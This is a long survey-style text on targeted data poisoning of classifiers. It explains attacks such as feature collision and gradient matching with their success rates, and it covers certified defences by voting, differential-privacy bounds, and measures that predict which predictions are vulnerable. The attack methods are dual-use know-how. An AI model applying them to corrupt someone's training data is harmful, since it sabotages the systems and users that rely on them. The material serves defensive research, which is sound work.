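Chen and colleagues also fed the same fake users to two recommender systems that learn parameters, one of them a neural network. With 2% fake users, the target item reached 22% and 26% of people on FilmTrust, compared with 13% on the nearest-neighbour system the attack was built for. But on MovieLens, it reached about 2.5% on both parametric systems and 9% on the nearest-neighbour system. The attacker did not need to know the model but had all the ratings. They left attacks with partial data for later work.

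Vartanian and colleagues added a precise way to choose new examples that flip many k-NN predictions at once, a proof that the best choice is hard to find, and a guarantee for the greedy attack. In *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023) later gave a different kind of guarantee, for an attacker who changes the labels of existing examples. They believed that no one had yet proved bounds for poisoning a geometric algorithm, although the first version of the paper by Vartanian and colleagues had appeared ten months earlier.

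The attacker can flip up to m training labels in a two-class problem, and the score is the number of predictions that become wrong. When the test inputs are a sample of ordinary data, the goal is to increase overall error. But with only two classes, making a prediction wrong is the same as choosing its label, so an attacker could also use a target pool as the test set.

The algorithm randomly divides the training examples into groups of nearby points. It chooses the size of the groups so that any given input has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being in the same group as all of its k nearest neighbours. It tries every possible set of label flips within each group, then works out how best to divide the budget of m flips between the groups. It loses only the inputs whose neighbours are split between groups, on average at most a fraction ε of the total. With ε = 0.1 and a pool of 50, the attack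 would on average come within five targets of the best possible score for any k.

The attack's running time is enormous. Even with k = 1, two features and ε = 0.1, the limit on the size of a single group is more than 10⁴⁸ examples, so the proof does not rule out having to try every set of flips in the whole dataset. The attack also changes labels instead of adding examples, so it does not settle another question Vartanian and colleagues left open, whether their greedy attack has a guarantee that does not weaken as k grows.

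## The goal as one known prediction, for any learner

An attacker who wants to control one known prediction can attack any learner that labels inputs, whether or not it has parameters. In Ma and colleagues' general problem, this is a label-targeting attack with a single chosen input. The attacker can either flip as many targets as possible within a fixed budget, or fix one target and look for the fewest changes to the training data that flip its prediction.

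A clean model can give several inputs the same label even though some of those labels are much easier to change than others. Trained on the six points, with class A at 0, 1 and 2 and class B at 8, 9 and 10, the nearest-centroid classifier labels inputs at 2, 3 and 4 as A. Suppose an attacker wants them labelled B and can add training examples anywhere between 0 and 10. Changing the label at 4 takes one added example, a B at 0. Changing it at 3 takes three Bs at 0, which move the boundary to 2.75. Changing it at 2 takes five examples, three Bs at 0 and two As at 10, which bring the B mean to 4.5 and the A mean to 4.6, so 2 is slightly closer to the B mean.

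Nobody can find the minimum number of changes for a neural network by trying every combination, but the number used in any successful attack is an upper bound.

### Clean-label attacks on neural networks

If the attacker controls the labels, the obvious attack is to add copies of the target with the wrong label, because a large network can fit almost any training example. The attack is harder if a person checks the labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, evaded such checks with a method called feature collision.

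Let f(x) be the output of the network's second-to-last layer for an image x. This list of numbers, the image's features, is all that the last layer uses to choose a label. Let t be the target, say a photograph of a fish, and let b be an ordinary photograph of a dog. The attacker looks for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog photograph. The number β sets the balance between them. A person will label the result "dog", although its features are close to the fish's.

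Many developers take a network that someone else has trained and retrain only its last layer, which leaves the features fixed. To fit the poisoned image, the last layer has to move its boundary so that the image falls on the dog side, and the fish next to it usually ends up there too. This is much like the attack on k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), in which the attacker places poison close to the target, but here the distance is between features instead of pixels.

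Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, with 1,099 different targets. One poisoned image among 1,801 training images changed the target's predicted label every time, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The set-up made the attack easier because the last layer had 2,048 weights and could fit every training image, including the poisoned one.

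When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, still starting from pretrained weights, a single poisoned image was not enough. The earlier layers adjusted until the poisoned image's features were back among those of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image and used 50 images made from different originals. This attack succeeded about 60% of the time in getting a bird labelled as a dog, and unusual targets were easier to get mislabelled.

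### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks trained from scratch. Their method starts from the example that a clean-label attacker cannot add, the target with the wrong label. If that example were in the training set, its gradient would push the parameters towards the wrong answer at each training step. The attacker instead makes small changes to permitted images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction:

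minimise 1 − cos(gradient on the mislabelled target, total gradient on the poisoned images)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. The poisoned images come from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to, so their labels are correct. The attacker calculates the gradients on one network already trained on clean data and doesn't have to simulate the victim's training. Gradient Canceling, Lu and colleagues' attack on overall accuracy, also works by arranging the poison's gradients, but it needs a target model at which they cancel the clean data's gradients, while gradient matching needs only a target input.

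Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step the victim takes also reduces the loss on the mislabelled target. Continued alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker optimises it for only one set of parameters. But in their measurements, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while training on clean data pushed the model away from the wrong label.

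They compared several methods on CIFAR-10, letting each alter 1% of the training images. The table shows how often newly trained networks gave the target the attacker's label, over ten targets and eight networks per target. Bullseye is a variant of feature collision, and MetaPoison is an earlier attack that simulates a few steps of the victim's training.

| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
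|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

Feature collision almost completely failed on the deeper network. Gradient matching was also sensitive to the set-up. When the victim randomly shifted, cropped and flipped images during training, as is common, its success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%, and recovered to 91.25% only when the attacker's calculation included the same operations. On a separate benchmark with tighter limits on pixel changes, the attack's success rate was 45% on ResNet-18 but only 8% on VGG11, a type of network it had not been designed for. Using several types of network to make the poison raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

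The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Altering 0.05% of them changed the target's label 80% of the time. That is still over 500 images for one prediction, and the experiments do not show whether fewer would have been enough.

### Risk at a fixed budget, robustness for a fixed target

Gao and colleagues defined two quantities that separate these questions. The targeted risk at budget b is the probability of drawing a test input that some attack with budget b makes the learner get wrong. The robustness of an input is the smallest budget an attack needs to make the learner get it wrong, which is 0 if the learner already does. Both quantities describe a learner and its training data rather than a finished model, because every change to the data leads to a new model.

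In the opening example, the inputs at 4, 3 and 2 have robustness 1, 3 and 5 against added examples. If each is equally likely to be the test input, the targeted risk is:

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted risk | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues proved that either quantity can be calculated from the other. The risk at budget b is the share of inputs whose robustness is at most b. In the other direction,

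average robustness = sum over b = 0, 1, 2, … of (1 − targeted risk at b)

The sum here is 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 3, which is also the average of 1, 3 and 5. The formula works because an input with robustness 3 survives budgets of 0, 1 and 2, and so counts towards three terms.

Under targeted risk, the attacker gets a separate budget for each input, so the risk can be much higher than the damage any one poisoned dataset does. On the six points, adding one B example at 0 flips the input at 4 to B, and adding one A example at 10 flips the input at 6 to A. So the targeted risk for these two inputs is 100% at a budget of one. But adding both examples together flips neither input, because the two means move toward each other by the same amount and the boundary stays at 5. To flip both inputs, the attacker has to reverse the order of the means, which takes five examples.

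### One vote is easy to count, many are not

The robustness of a k-NN prediction follows directly from the votes. Let the margin be the number of votes for the correct label minus the number for its strongest rival. If the attacker can replace training examples and a tie counts as a success, then

robustness = margin / 2, rounded up

With k = 5 and a vote of four to one, the margin is 3. Relabelling one of the four majority neighbours leaves a vote of three to two, but relabelling two flips the prediction. No attack can flip it with fewer replacements, because b replacements change at most b of the k neighbours, and each changed neighbour reduces the margin by at most two.

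This count is exact and needs no search. When a pool of targets shares one budget, the attacker must again search for overlaps, which Vartanian and colleagues proved to be NP-hard. Defenders can face a similar difficulty with bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and lets them vote. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a certificate for how many predictions survive an attack with one shared budget, but calculating it also means solving an NP-hard problem.

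For most parametric learners, no such formula exists even for a single target. Gao and colleagues used a heuristic attack when comparing k-NN with several other learners. Such an attack can give only an upper limit on robustness, and a lower limit requires a proof.

### Voting protects against a slowly growing budget

Gao and colleagues also asked whether a learner can keep its targeted risk low as the amount of data grows. They started from standard PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. A learner PAC-learns a class of rules if, whenever some rule in the class is always right, enough clean data makes the learner's error on new inputs as small as desired. This must hold with high probability and for every distribution of inputs.

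They proved that any class that is PAC-learnable from clean data stays learnable under attack if the budget b grows more slowly than the number of examples m. The learner splits the data into about √(bm) groups of about √(m/b) examples each, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. One altered example affects only one group, so the attacker can spoil at most b groups, which is a fraction of about √(b/m).

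Suppose the attacker's budget is the square root of m, the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the attacker can alter 100. The learner trains 1,000 classifiers on ten examples each, so the attacker can spoil 10% of the votes. With 100 million examples, the attacker can alter 10,000, but the learner trains a million classifiers on 100 examples each, so the attacker can spoil only 1% of the votes. The classifiers also improve because each has more training examples.

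The vote also has to be decisive on most inputs. If the classifiers are wrong 2% of the time on average, a third or more of them can be wrong on at most 6% of inputs. On the remaining inputs, more than two-thirds are right, so the attacker has to flip the predictions of at least a sixth of the classifiers to change the outcome.

A majority vote among rules from a class may not belong to that class. For instance, a vote among linear classifiers can have a jagged boundary. Another method from Gao and colleagues avoids this by training one classifier on a random sample of √(m/b) examples. The probability that the sample contains any poison is at most √(b/m). The method works only if the attacker cannot predict the sample, and it gives no certificate.

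### What goes wrong with a constant share

If the attacker can alter a fixed share η of the data, the attacker's share of the vote no longer shrinks unless the groups stop growing. Gao and colleagues used half-spaces in three dimensions to prove that the consequences can be severe. A half-space rule divides the space with a plane through the origin and gives each side its own label.

Half of the examples lie on a horizontal circle above the origin, with the label +1, and the other half lie on a matching circle below it, with the label −1. A horizontal plane separates them perfectly. To change the prediction for a target on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels of all the examples in a short arc around the target and in the arc directly opposite on the lower circle. Each arc holds a share η/3 of the data, so the attack almost always stays within the budget. A tilted plane now fits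 the altered data perfectly. To the learner, these look like clean data for which the tilted plane is the true rule, so a learner that reliably finds true rules will find this one and get the target wrong.

The attacker can do this for any target on either circle. If the arc were always centred on the target, a learner that can produce rules other than half-spaces might identify the target from the arc's midpoint, so the attacker places the arc randomly around the target.

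The result shows that for any fixed η, however small, and any learner that PAC-learns half-spaces from clean data, there is some distribution of inputs for which the targeted risk gets arbitrarily close to 1, given enough data. It does not cover every distribution or every learner. To show a risk of 90% when η is 1%, the proof needs a learner whose error on clean data is guaranteed to be below about 0.0017%.

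### A kinder distribution

The attack on the circles needs little poisoned data because few examples lie between the old plane and the tilted one. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a tilt of the same size changes the predicted labels of many more examples, and the attacker needs enough poisoned data to outweigh all of them.

Let the sphere have d dimensions, in the sense that each input is a list of d numbers. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, and a typical point is at an angle of about 1/√d radians from it. The boundary of a half-space is such an equator. To flip a typical target, the attacker therefore has to tilt the boundary by about 1/√d. Two half-spaces at an angle θ disagree on a share θ/π of the sphere. The tilted rule starts with that many mistakes on the clean data and the true rule with none, so the attacker has to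 alter about half of those examples to make the tilted rule fit equally well. That gives

critical budget ≈ m / (2π√d)

The attack needs to control about 1.6% of the data with 100 dimensions and about 0.16% with 10,000, because typical inputs are closer to the boundary in higher dimensions.

This rough calculation gives the right scaling, but the proven limits are far apart. With 10,000 dimensions, Gao and colleagues' results guarantee that 99% of predictions are correct and certified if the attacker alters at most 0.002% of the data. They guarantee a targeted risk of about 99% only if the attacker can alter 20%. The targeted-risk result also applies only to learners that must output a half-space and that PAC-learn the class from clean data.

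### Giving up perfect accuracy

Learners that are not PAC learners can avoid the impossibility theorem. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) also used a vote in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, but fixed each group at about 1/(7η) examples, however much data there is. If η is 0.1%, each group has about 143 examples. With 100,000 examples, there are about 700 groups, and the attacker can spoil 100 of them. With ten times as much data, there are about 7,000 groups, and the attacker can still spoil only a seventh of them.

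More data gives this learner more classifiers without making any of them more accurate. Its error on clean data therefore need not go to zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the circles example, the attacker flips labels in arcs that hold about 0.067% of the data, so fewer than one group in ten contains an altered example. Most of the classifiers are therefore trained only on clean data, while a single learner trained on all the data fits every altered example.

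This protection has a drawback that depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For half-spaces through the origin, the VC dimension equals the number of dimensions, d. When some rule in the class is always right, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best achievable targeted risk is dη, up to a constant factor. Gao and colleagues had already noted that this risk must be at least proportional to η.

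To see where d comes from, suppose the data contains d rare inputs, each making up slightly less than a share η of it, and the label of one gives no information about the labels of the others. An attacker who knows which of these inputs the learner will be tested on can replace every example of it, so the learner has to guess its label. This works for any of the d inputs, so inputs making up nearly dη of the data are vulnerable. An attacker who does not know the test input can replace every example of only one of them.

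The optimal error without a known target is therefore much lower. For a closely related kind of corruption, Kearns and Li's limit corresponds to an error of about η/(1 − η), which learners that output a fixed rule can reach. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that randomised learners can halve this error. When η is 1%, the two errors are 1.01% and 0.51%, whatever the VC dimension.

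### When no rule is perfect

In most real problems, even the best rule in the class makes some mistakes. Theorists call this the agnostic case, and learners are harder to defend in it. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force the learner's error to about twice the best rule's.

Suppose, for example, that a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will land on the more common side. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time, and no other rule does better. The more common side usually comes up no more than 5,100 times, so an attacker who knows the next toss can make the learner wrong nearly every time by altering about 100 tosses, or 1%, to reverse the majority when needed.

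Randomness helps the learner a lot. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that draws about 1/η tosses at random and follows their majority. If η is 1%, a sample of 100 tosses contains about one altered toss, and that toss decides the majority in only about one sample in ten. The learner's excess error (its error beyond that of the best rule) is of order √η.

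For a class with VC dimension d, an attacker can concentrate on the part of the data that affects the target, perhaps 1/d of it. The attacker's share of that part is then dη, and the excess error is of order √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues proved that this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their general learner chooses a rule at random, with probability proportional to exp(−λ × the rule's training error), where λ controls how strongly it prefers accurate rules. A version of the learner has the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers before altering the data.

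These theorems describe how error grows with η and d, but they are of little use for predicting a particular system's error. With the constants Chornomaz and colleagues proved, the upper bound on excess error is still about 53 percentage points when dη is one in a million.

### Certificates from counting votes

Voting also gives certificates for individual predictions, and these can be useful in practice. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each training example to one of many groups by a fixed function of the example itself. They train one neural network on each group and take a vote.

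Suppose 11 networks vote on a photograph, eight for "stop sign" and three for "speed limit". Adding or deleting one training example changes one group and so at most one vote. After two such changes, "stop sign" still wins by at least six to five. A third change could give "speed limit" a majority, so the certificate is two. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different group.

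The calculation is the same as for the margin in k-NN, where the voters are training examples instead of networks. The count gives the exact robustness for k-NN but only a lower limit here, because one bad example may not change a network's vote. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction will not change, so the prediction may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added examples, about 0.8% of the training set, but at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine, about 0.02%. With more groups, the attacker has to change more votes, but each network learns from less data, which is a bigger problem for photographs than for digits. The attacks in *Witches' Brew* altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, far more than this certificate covers, although they were attacks on single networks.

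*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example in several networks. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a correct prediction needs at least n clean examples, a training set of N can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each voter uses the most data-efficient learner. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from learners that need less data rather than from better voting schemes.

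### The limit from differential privacy

The bound that Ma and colleagues derived from differential privacy needs no vote, only the limit of exp(ε) on how far one changed example can multiply any probability. The expected cost is an average over models, weighted by their probabilities, so if the cost is never negative, one change can divide it by at most exp(ε). Repeating the argument for k changes gives

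expected cost after the attack ≥ exp(−kε) × expected cost on clean data

It follows that the attacker has to change at least (ln τ)/ε examples to divide the expected cost by τ. If the cost is never positive, as when the attacker earns a reward for success, the same minimum applies to multiplying the expected cost by τ.

For a single known prediction, both versions apply, and one can be much stronger. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the target gets the attacker's label in 1% of training runs on clean data, which the attacker wants to raise to 50%. If the cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the expected cost must fall from 0.99 to 0.5, which takes at least seven changes. If the cost is 0 for failure and −1 for success, the expected cost must fall from −0.01 to −0.5, a fiftyfold increase in magnitude, which takes at least 40. Both minimums are valid, so the attacker needs at least 40 changes.

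A weaker form of differential privacy also allows the probabilities to differ by a small extra amount δ, so the guarantee disappears after enough changes to the training data. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.00001 and a cost of 1 for failure, the lower bound on the expected cost reaches zero after 93 changes.

If ε stays fixed while the attacker controls a constant share of a growing dataset, k grows with the data and the bound soon becomes useless. The randomised learner of Chornomaz and colleagues avoids this because it depends on each rule's average training error. The effect of one example therefore shrinks in proportion as the dataset grows, and a fixed share of the examples has the same total effect at any size.

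In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the attacks did less damage than the bound allows, so private learners may be safer than the theory guarantees. But the noise that protects them also makes them less accurate. When Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

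## Whether closeness between models predicts which predictions change

An attacker who aims for a target model assumes that a trained model close to the target will behave like it. Suya and colleagues defend this assumption for convex learners, where it makes poisoning much easier to analyse. The opposing view is that only predictions matter. If an attacker wants one email delivered, success depends only on whether the filter delivers it, not on how close the filter's parameters are to those of any target model.

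### The same poison, two learners

A measure based on one learner can be badly misleading about another. In the six-point example, class A is at 0, 1 and 2 and class B is at 8, 9 and 10. If the attacker adds a B at −30, the class B mean falls from 9 to −0.75, which is below the class A mean of 1. The nearest-centroid classifier then labels everything above 0.125 as A, so it misclassifies four of the six clean points (the A at 0 and all three Bs). The 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier changes its answer only for inputs below −15 and still classifies all six correctly.

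Adding a class B example at 1.1 does the reverse. The 1-NN classifier then labels an input at 1.2 as B, because the new example is closer than the class A example at 1. The nearest-centroid boundary moves only from 5 to about 4.01, so 1.2 is still well inside class A.

| Added example | Movement of the class B mean | Clean points wrong, nearest-centroid | Clean points wrong, 1-NN | Label at 1.2, nearest-centroid | Label at 1.2, 1-NN |
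|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at −30 | 9.75 | 4 | 0 | A | A |
| B at 1.1 | 1.975 | 0 | 0 | A | B |

The B at −30 moves the class means about five times as far as the other attack does. That distance is a fair guide to the damage to the nearest-centroid classifier, but it is useless to an attacker who wants to change the 1-NN label at 1.2.

Parameter distance can mislead even about the nearest-centroid classifier itself. This matters because supporters of target models can reply that nobody would use class means to predict what k-NN will do. Suppose the mean is 4.9 for class A and 5.1 for class B, so inputs below 5 are classified as A. Swapping the two means moves each by only 0.2 but reverses every prediction. Large changes can also have no effect. Means of −20 for A and 30 for B give exactly the same predictions as means of 1 and 9, although each mean differs by 21.

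### What closeness guarantees for a linear classifier

The loss-based distance is a better guide because it limits behaviour on every permitted input at once. It is the largest amount by which one model's loss exceeds another's on any permitted example. For a linear SVM, we can work out what this distance guarantees about labels. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m = y θ·x is the margin, so a model gives x the label y exactly when its loss is below 1.

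Suppose the trained model is within 0.1 of the target, and the target gives an input the attacker's label with a margin of 0.3. The target's loss is 0.7, so the trained model's loss is at most 0.8 and it gives the same label. If the target's margin is only 0.05, the trained model's loss could be as high as 1.05, and its label could differ. In general, a trained model within ε of the target gives the same label as the target wherever the target's margin is larger than ε, provided ε is less than 1.

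Suya and colleagues also proved that SVMs close in this sense have similar parameters. If the absolute values of each model's parameters sum to at most r, and the loss-based distance is at most ε, then their parameters differ by at most rε in total. With r = 10 and ε = 0.01, the total difference is at most 0.1.

The proof needs only one test input. Each of its features is +1/r where the first model has the larger parameter and −1/r where it has the smaller one. Both models' scores θ·x on this input lie between −1 and 1, so with the label −1 the hinge loss never reaches its flat part. The two losses therefore differ by exactly the total parameter difference divided by r, which is at most ε. Conversely, if no feature is larger than q in size, a total parameter difference of ε changes the loss on any example by at most qε.

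How much this guarantees depends on how close the poisoned model gets to the target. Suya and colleagues stopped their attack on SVMs once the distance fell to 2.0 for Dogfish, 0.1 for MNIST 1–7 and 0.01 for Adult. The guarantee covers every input except those very near the target's boundary when the distance is 0.01, but no inputs when it is 2.0. Even so, the poisoned models on Dogfish had accuracies of 89.8%, 82.0% and 71.7%, compared with 89.3%, 78.3% and 67.2% for their targets. The distance is a maximum over all permitted inputs, and the difference on real photographs is probably much smaller.

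The same experiments include a case where the model further from the target did more harm. When both attacks aimed for the MNIST 1–7 target with roughly 15% error, the KKT attack produced a model further from the target than the other attack's, but its accuracy was 82.7%, slightly below the target's 83.3%. So for SVMs, getting close enough to a harmful model is sufficient to match its harm, but not necessary.

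*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) gives the broadest support for the distance view. It extends the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* to a wider range of target models, which mislabelled between 50% and 100% of each group. The loss difference between the target and clean models again predicted how hard a group was to attack.

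Rose and colleagues also compared the number of examples each attack used with the lowest proven minimum for any of its targets. An attack that used fewer must have succeeded by producing some quite different model. This happened very rarely, so most of the attacks probably worked by getting close to one of their targets. But the first target was not always the best. On synthetic data, about 30% of the most efficient attacks came from a second round, which used the model reached in the first round as the new target.

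### Distance without direction

These results concern distance to a harmful target. Distance from the clean model is a much poorer guide to damage. Lu and colleagues showed this by comparing the 2022 poisoning attack, at a 3% poisoning ratio, with a method that directly overwrites the parameters in a harmful direction. They measured the change in parameters relative to the size of the original parameters, so a change of 0.5 is half that size.

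| Learner on MNIST | Parameter change from poisoning | Accuracy lost to poisoning | Accuracy lost to a direct change of 0.5 | Accuracy lost to a direct change of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 points | 22.55 points | 70.87 points |
| Three-layer network | 0.55 | 1.50 points | 20.03 points | 66.90 points |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 points | 24.78 points | 86.15 points |

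On the convolutional network, poisoning moved the parameters about 50% further than direct corruption did but reduced accuracy by less than a twentieth as much. The contrast is even greater for logistic regression. Part of the reason may be that a linear classifier's labels don't depend on the overall scale of its parameters. Multiplying them all by 3.45 is a relative change of 2.45, but it changes no labels.

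The comparison is consistent with the claim that closeness to a harmful target does harm, because the 2022 attack was not aiming for the corrupted model. When Lu and colleagues used Gradient Canceling to aim for that model, with as much poison as their reachability threshold required, the convolutional network lost 23.77 points, almost all of the 24.78 lost by the corrupted model itself. Across five learners on three datasets, poisoning at the threshold caused between 92% and 98% of the target's damage. Aiming for a target model gives an attack a direction in which to move the learner, which mattered in the first comparison.

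Two networks can match in accuracy and still make different predictions. The poisoned network and its target each misclassified about a quarter of the test images, but not necessarily the same ones. If their mistakes did not overlap, the networks would disagree on about half the test set. That would not matter to an attacker who only wants to lower overall accuracy, but an attacker targeting a particular image would need to know which mistakes the poisoned network makes.

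### One function, many sets of parameters

For neural networks, parameter distance has a further problem, which is that very different parameters can compute exactly the same function. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

3 · max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, −x)

The first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has weights of −1 and −2. If we swap the two units along with their weights, we add the same two terms in the other order, so every output stays the same. But the list of parameters changes from (1, −1, 3, −2) to (−1, 1, −2, 3). The distance between the two lists is about 7.6, which is 1.97 times the norm of the original list. By this measure, which is the one used in the table, the swap is a larger change than either of the MNIST networks underwent.

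A layer with ten hidden units has more than 3.6 million such orderings. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) points out that convolutional networks have the same property, because their filters can be reordered if the adjacent layers change to match.

*Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if a parameter change of a given size can alter the output on any input by at most L times that size, then the average difference between two models' outputs is at most L times their parameter distance. Close parameters therefore imply close functions, though the bound means little if L is large. Close functions can still have distant parameters, as the reordering example shows.

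Separately trained networks often reach similar functions with very different parameters. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of networks trained on a problem in number theory, pairs of the 50 models agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. Yet large barriers separated the models in parameter space, meaning that blends of two models' parameters performed much worse than either model.

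Parameter distance can also be a poor guide within a single training run. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measured the distance between two functions f and g on N ordinary inputs by

‖f − g‖² ≈ (1/N) · [|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|² + … + |f(x_N) − g(x_N)|²]

As a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, its parameters and the function it computed both moved further from their starting points, although the ratio between the two distances changed during training. But for most of the run, the epochs (passes through the training data) that moved the parameters furthest tended to change the function least. The parameters of three networks with different random starts moved further apart from the beginning of training, while their functions followed almost the same path during the early stages.

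A victim who starts training from different random weights may end up far from the target model's parameters whether or not the poison works. Function distance avoids this problem, but an average over many inputs can miss a difference on the one input the attacker cares about. Two networks that agree on 99.2% of 10,000 test images still disagree on 80, and the attacker's image could be among them.

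The loss-based distance covers every input, but it is hard to measure for a neural network. When Suya and colleagues attacked a small network to make it label 1s as 7s, the measured distance appeared to converge while accuracy on the 1s hardly changed. They suspected a mismatch between the attacker's objective and the loss function. But if the true distance had become small, and the target network confidently labelled most 1s as 7s, the trained network would have done so too. Either the measured distance levelled off well above zero, or the search missed inputs on which the two networks still differed a lot.

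A later version of the attack supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Suya and colleagues restricted the poison to real digits with the wrong label. Both the loss difference on those digits and the distance between parameters then fell smoothly to zero, and the attack worked much better than random label flipping. They assumed for this result that the attacker knew the victim's starting weights. Without that knowledge, the results varied a lot between sets of starting weights.

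### What an average success rate hides

Counting predictions avoids these measurement problems, but a single success rate can also be misleading. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, used gradient matching to attack the first 100 photographs of planes in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to make the networks label each plane as each of the nine other classes, 900 attacks in all, and repeated every attack on eight networks with different starting weights.

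The success rate varied widely between attacks, which an average would not show. An average of 75%, for example, could mean that every attack worked on six of the eight networks, or that three-quarters of the attacks worked on all eight and the rest on none.

Earlier evaluations, including the ten-target evaluation in *Witches' Brew*, average results over randomly selected images. This is a reasonable way to compare two attacks on the same images, but the average does not show whether a particular image is an easy target, which a defender trying to protect that image needs to know.

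Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which predictions poisoning would change. Their simplest predictor is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions that an image receives during training on clean data. They trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they selected the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They attacked each image on eight networks, once for each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 72,000 attacks. In each attack, the poison made up 1% of the training set.

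Images with high EPA were much harder to attack on average. Three photographs of cars show the range:

| EPA | Success rate over 72 attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.9988 | 22.22% |
| 0.6775 | 90.28% |
| 0.0275 | 98.61% |

The last car is a questionable success for the attacker, because networks trained on clean data nearly always misclassified it anyway. The results on a partly pretrained network are easier to interpret, because Xu and colleagues only used images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA images and 28.4% of low-EPA ones. Its Bullseye variant succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively.

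When Xu and colleagues tried to get planes labelled as birds, EPA was a better guide than the finished model's confidence to which predictions were hard to change. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on a group of planes with an average confidence of 99.85% in the correct label. It succeeded 90.5% of the time on another group, which had a higher confidence, 99.99%, but a lower EPA.

A larger budget did not make the targets equally vulnerable either. For the ten hardest targets, those with the highest EPA, raising the poison from 1% to 5% of the training set raised the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. For the ten easiest, those with the lowest EPA, a fiftieth of that larger amount (0.1%) was enough for a success rate of 70%.

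### Distance as a predictor of success

EPA gives each image one score, whatever label the attacker wants. To compare labels, Xu and colleagues defined a poisoning distance. They start with a clean network with parameters w and calculate the gradient g of the loss on the target image with the attacker's label. The poisoning distance δ is the smallest step size η for which the network with parameters

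w − η · g

gives the image that label. A search that repeatedly halves the range finds δ without any poisoned data or retraining.

Despite its name, δ is a step size, and the change in parameters has length δ‖g‖. If δ is 0.1 for two targets whose gradients have lengths 5 and 20, the parameters move by 0.5 for the first and by 2 for the second. The study therefore does not test whether parameter distance in the usual sense predicts success. δ also does not measure how close a poisoned network came to a target, because the altered network is a stand-in that no poison has to reproduce.

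The third predictor, τ, estimates the minimum share of poison needed to produce this stand-in by applying the reachability threshold to it. For one image and all nine wrong labels, calculating δ takes 1.3 seconds and calculating τ takes about 30, while a single attack on a network trained from scratch can take up to an hour and 40 minutes.

For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that was hardest to obtain with the easiest one. Both δ and τ should be larger for the harder label, and each was larger in eight of the ten classes. The table shows the three classes where at least one predictor failed, along with ships, where both worked.

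| True class | Success rate, hardest and easiest label | δ, hardest and easiest | τ, hardest and easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 67%, 93% | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.336%, 0.232% |
| Cat | 92%, 99% | 0.093, 0.095 (reversed) | 0.049%, 0.043% |
| Dog | 91%, 98% | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.095%, 0.246% (reversed) |
| Horse | 69%, 87% | 0.106, 0.137 (reversed) | 0.081%, 0.123% (reversed) |

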